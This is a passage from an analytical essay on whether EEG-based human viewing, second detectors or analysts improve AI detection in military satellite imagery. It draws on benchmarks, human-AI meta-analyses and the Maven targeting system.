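where agreement means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of images, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and both fail on 5.5% of the images. With independent errors, both would fail on only 1%.

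Li, Klein and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that people's errors were more like other people's errors than any model's were. So a person can often correct a model's mistakes, even when the model is more accurate overall, but the correction may not come through in an EEG decoder's output.

### Mistakes on easy images

Models released since then are much stronger, but they still make visual mistakes that people find surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, some with images and some without. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close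 variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%.

Much of that fall is expected when a model has to succeed repeatedly. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. It matters more that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The questions were built from ones that at least one model had failed, so the error rates don't represent ordinary images.

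Two other benchmarks also show models falling short of people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions that ordinary people can answer reliably by looking, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them. The gap is wider in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests quick inferences from a scene, such as what someone intends or what is about to fall. People passed 93.1% of its items, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort.

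These results are good evidence that human vision is not obsolete in general, but weaker evidence about triage, which only requires noticing that an image chip contains a launcher. Inferring what people in a scene intend is closer to what an analyst does after finding something.

### The cost in viewing time

Manor and colleagues cut 100 square kilometres of imagery into 9,411 chips. At ten chips a second, one viewer would need just under 16 minutes without breaks to see them all, which is only about 380 square kilometres an hour. Larger chips with less overlap would cover more ground, as Honeywell's did, but they suit only large targets.

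Better electrodes or decoders would not change these figures, because the time is spent showing the images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says the volume of its data could triple in five to ten years. If it does, EEG triage would need three times as many viewers.

### Cheaper second opinions

An agency that wants to improve a good detector could add a second detector instead of a viewer. For two equally good sources, the combination formula simplifies to

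z² = 2z₁² / (1 + ρ)

Two detectors at 0.99 would do better than one detector plus the EEG from the night-time study, as long as the correlation between the two detectors was below about 0.74. This holds even if the EEG's errors were fully independent of the detector's. The second detector also would not take up anyone's time.

EEG is harder to replace when the detector is weaker. In that study, EEG and YOLOv3 together reached 0.912. Two detectors as good as YOLOv3 was there would match that only if their correlation was about 0.35 or lower. The correlation could easily be higher, because Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that most models made similar errors even when their designs were very different. Errors differed more between two networks of the same design if they had been trained on very different images, which suggests choosing a second detector with different training data. Replacing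 YOLOv3 with a better model might be simpler.

The other alternative is for an analyst to look at fewer chips for longer. A viewer spends 941 seconds on all 9,411 chips, and in that time an analyst could spend ten seconds on each of 94. With a detector at 0.99, about that many empty chips would rank above a target on average. In ten seconds, an analyst can zoom in, check the surroundings and perhaps open last week's image of the same place. This is probably a better use of the time for any target that the detector ranks fairly high.

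An analyst who opens only the chips a detector ranks highest will miss a target ranked near the bottom. A person viewing the images by rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) sees every chip, including those the detector ranks low. This is the best remaining argument for having a person view everything quickly, and it applies to targets that people notice at a glance but detectors miss entirely.

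### When people and AI work together

Experiments outside the military show that adding a person to a good system can make it worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

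| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people classified photographs of birds and identified fake hotel reviews. On the bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while people who could see the AI's answer reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed only 55%, and people with the AI reached 69%, less than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

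If the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60% are typical, soldiers who check Maven's detections should do better than either alone. If the detector were more accurate than the soldiers, their checking could lower accuracy. The pooled results show only a tendency, though, and results varied widely between experiments.

These findings also don't show that combining EEG with a detector is a bad idea. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. In EEG fusion, a program combines two scores instead, so the viewer never has to decide whether to trust the detector. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains are well documented when a program statistically combines independent human and AI judgements.

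One objection to the poor average result for combining people with AI is that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. In those conditions, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback it did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The contrast was clearest when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No experiment varied the feedback directly, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

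The objection is reasonable, but it may not reassure imagery analysts much, because an analyst who rejects a detection in hostile territory may never learn what was there.

The evidence from medicine is more hopeful. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors. The cases were written descriptions, so the result supports combining independent opinions but doesn't test visual recognition. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a review, reports that across radiology, pathology and decision support, clinicians with AI often do better than either alone. The pooled average from Vaccaro and colleagues is less favourable, and is stronger evidence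 than a general statement in a review.

Pierson, the former analysis director at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses radiology as a model for imagery analysis. Pierson considers it most effective for software to make the first pass and a doctor to remain responsible for the diagnosis. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because imagery analysts may have no equivalent of a biopsy to show later whether the software was right, and adversaries may deliberately disguise military targets.

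### Where to put the person

One argument for keeping a human viewer in the search is that people and detectors make different errors. A detector fails in the same way on every copy of a difficult scene, and a whole force may depend on the same detector. A person who sees every image might notice the failure, but viewing takes time, and attention lapses during hours of watching for something rare.

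Showing people only the doubtful or unfamiliar cases is a proposal that would take less human effort. In Marathe and colleagues' simulation, this cut errors by more than a third, although they assumed that the analyst made no mistakes. The approach works if the system is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong.

Image-language models seem poor at predicting which kinds of visual question they will do worse on, at least when asked. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports on 33 models that predicted their own scores on different kinds of question. Given two kinds, their predictions identified the harder one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Including other examples in the prompt raised this to between 58% and 68%. The average scores of the other models identified the harder kind 94% of the time.

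An agency should therefore use measured results on similar images, rather than a model's description of its own abilities, to decide which cases need a person. The experiment concerned predictions about whole categories of question, so a detector's confidence score for a single image may be a better guide. But a detector can also be wrong with high confidence, and if it scores a target near zero, the image will not be among the doubtful cases sent to a person.

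Random checks can catch some of those misses, but when targets are rare, a person must look at many images to find each one. Suppose a detector has missed 20 targets among 9,128 chips that nobody plans to open. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, with a one-in-three chance of containing none. It makes more sense to send a person images from an unfamiliar place or a new season, because detectors have failed in those conditions before.

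Pierson would go further and make people justify any manual scanning, on the principle "Machines see first. Humans decide." Analysts would spend their time on meaning, intent and consequences, which Pierson presents as a return to the work that needs them. The volume of imagery makes some version of this hard to avoid.

However, an analyst usually has to look at an image to judge it. Deciding whether a truck is carrying missiles or pipes takes a clear view and enough time, and the analyst can consider only the trucks that the software has found. Under Pierson's proposal, software does the searching and people check what it finds, so they can look more slowly and carefully.

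A human check is useful only if the person exercises judgement, and someone who nominally makes the final decision may exercise very little. GZERO Media (2026) reports Katrina Manson's account of an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as Maven suggested targets, with little idea of why it had flagged them. Manson gives the system's rate as 5,000 targets a day, which is one about every 17 seconds around the clock. Several people can share the work, but each still needs time to disagree.

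Human judgement is still needed in an attack because somebody has to weigh the risk to bystanders and answer for the result, and a better detector does neither. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all if an AI is more accurate, but that question leaves aside ethical and legal considerations, which can't be ignored in an attack.

### Human seeing in training labels

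Automatic detection still depends on people looking at images, but they do much of that looking before the search. When someone draws a box around a launcher and names it, that label can train a detector for every later search. For example, the network that searched millions of image chips of south-eastern China was trained on fewer than 100 labelled missile sites. An RSVP viewer's response to a chip helps rank only that chip, unless someone also uses the response as a label.

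The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans to spend more than $700 million on labelling, probably over several years, according to a news item on its website. The agency also wants to turn analysts' routine observations into labels and collect more of their feedback on its models. An analyst who corrects a detection would then also improve later searches.

Good labels take expertise. Pierson stresses the need for edge cases and negative examples, such as pipes on a lorry that resemble missiles. Labelling mistakes can also carry over into the detector. If the labellers overlook a launcher under a net, the detector will learn to treat it as background.

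People may need to label fewer images. Pierson notes that newer models need fewer specially labelled images, and software can label some images itself. But someone still has to establish what the test images contain in order to check whether the detector works. For a new launcher, that takes a person with a good image, plenty of time and possibly other intelligence.

### Neural interfaces at machine speed

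Replacing button presses or speech with a neural interface, which is meant to help people keep up with machines, saves little time in image search because a P300 begins only two or three tenths of a second before a typical button press. The interface also helps identify which of several rapid images caused the response, but a person still can't take in hundreds of images a second, as a detector can with enough computers.

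Even a perfect decoder could recover only what the viewer noticed in a tenth or a fifth of a second, and on most of the 2021 tests the best models already did better than people given that short a view. The case for using human vision is stronger when people have time to look, but then a mouse or a few words are enough to report what they see.

A faster way to respond helps judgement even less. The targeter who kept clicking "accept" could already answer quickly enough. He lacked a reason for each detection and the time to check it, which electrodes don't provide.

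The case for a neural interface therefore depends on targets that people notice at a glance, that current models miss, and that appear too fast for people to respond by pressing a button. To test it, researchers would collect images that a current detector gets wrong and mix them into a much larger set. They would compare the detector's results with those from EEG, button presses, a second detector, and an analyst who spends the same total time on fewer images.
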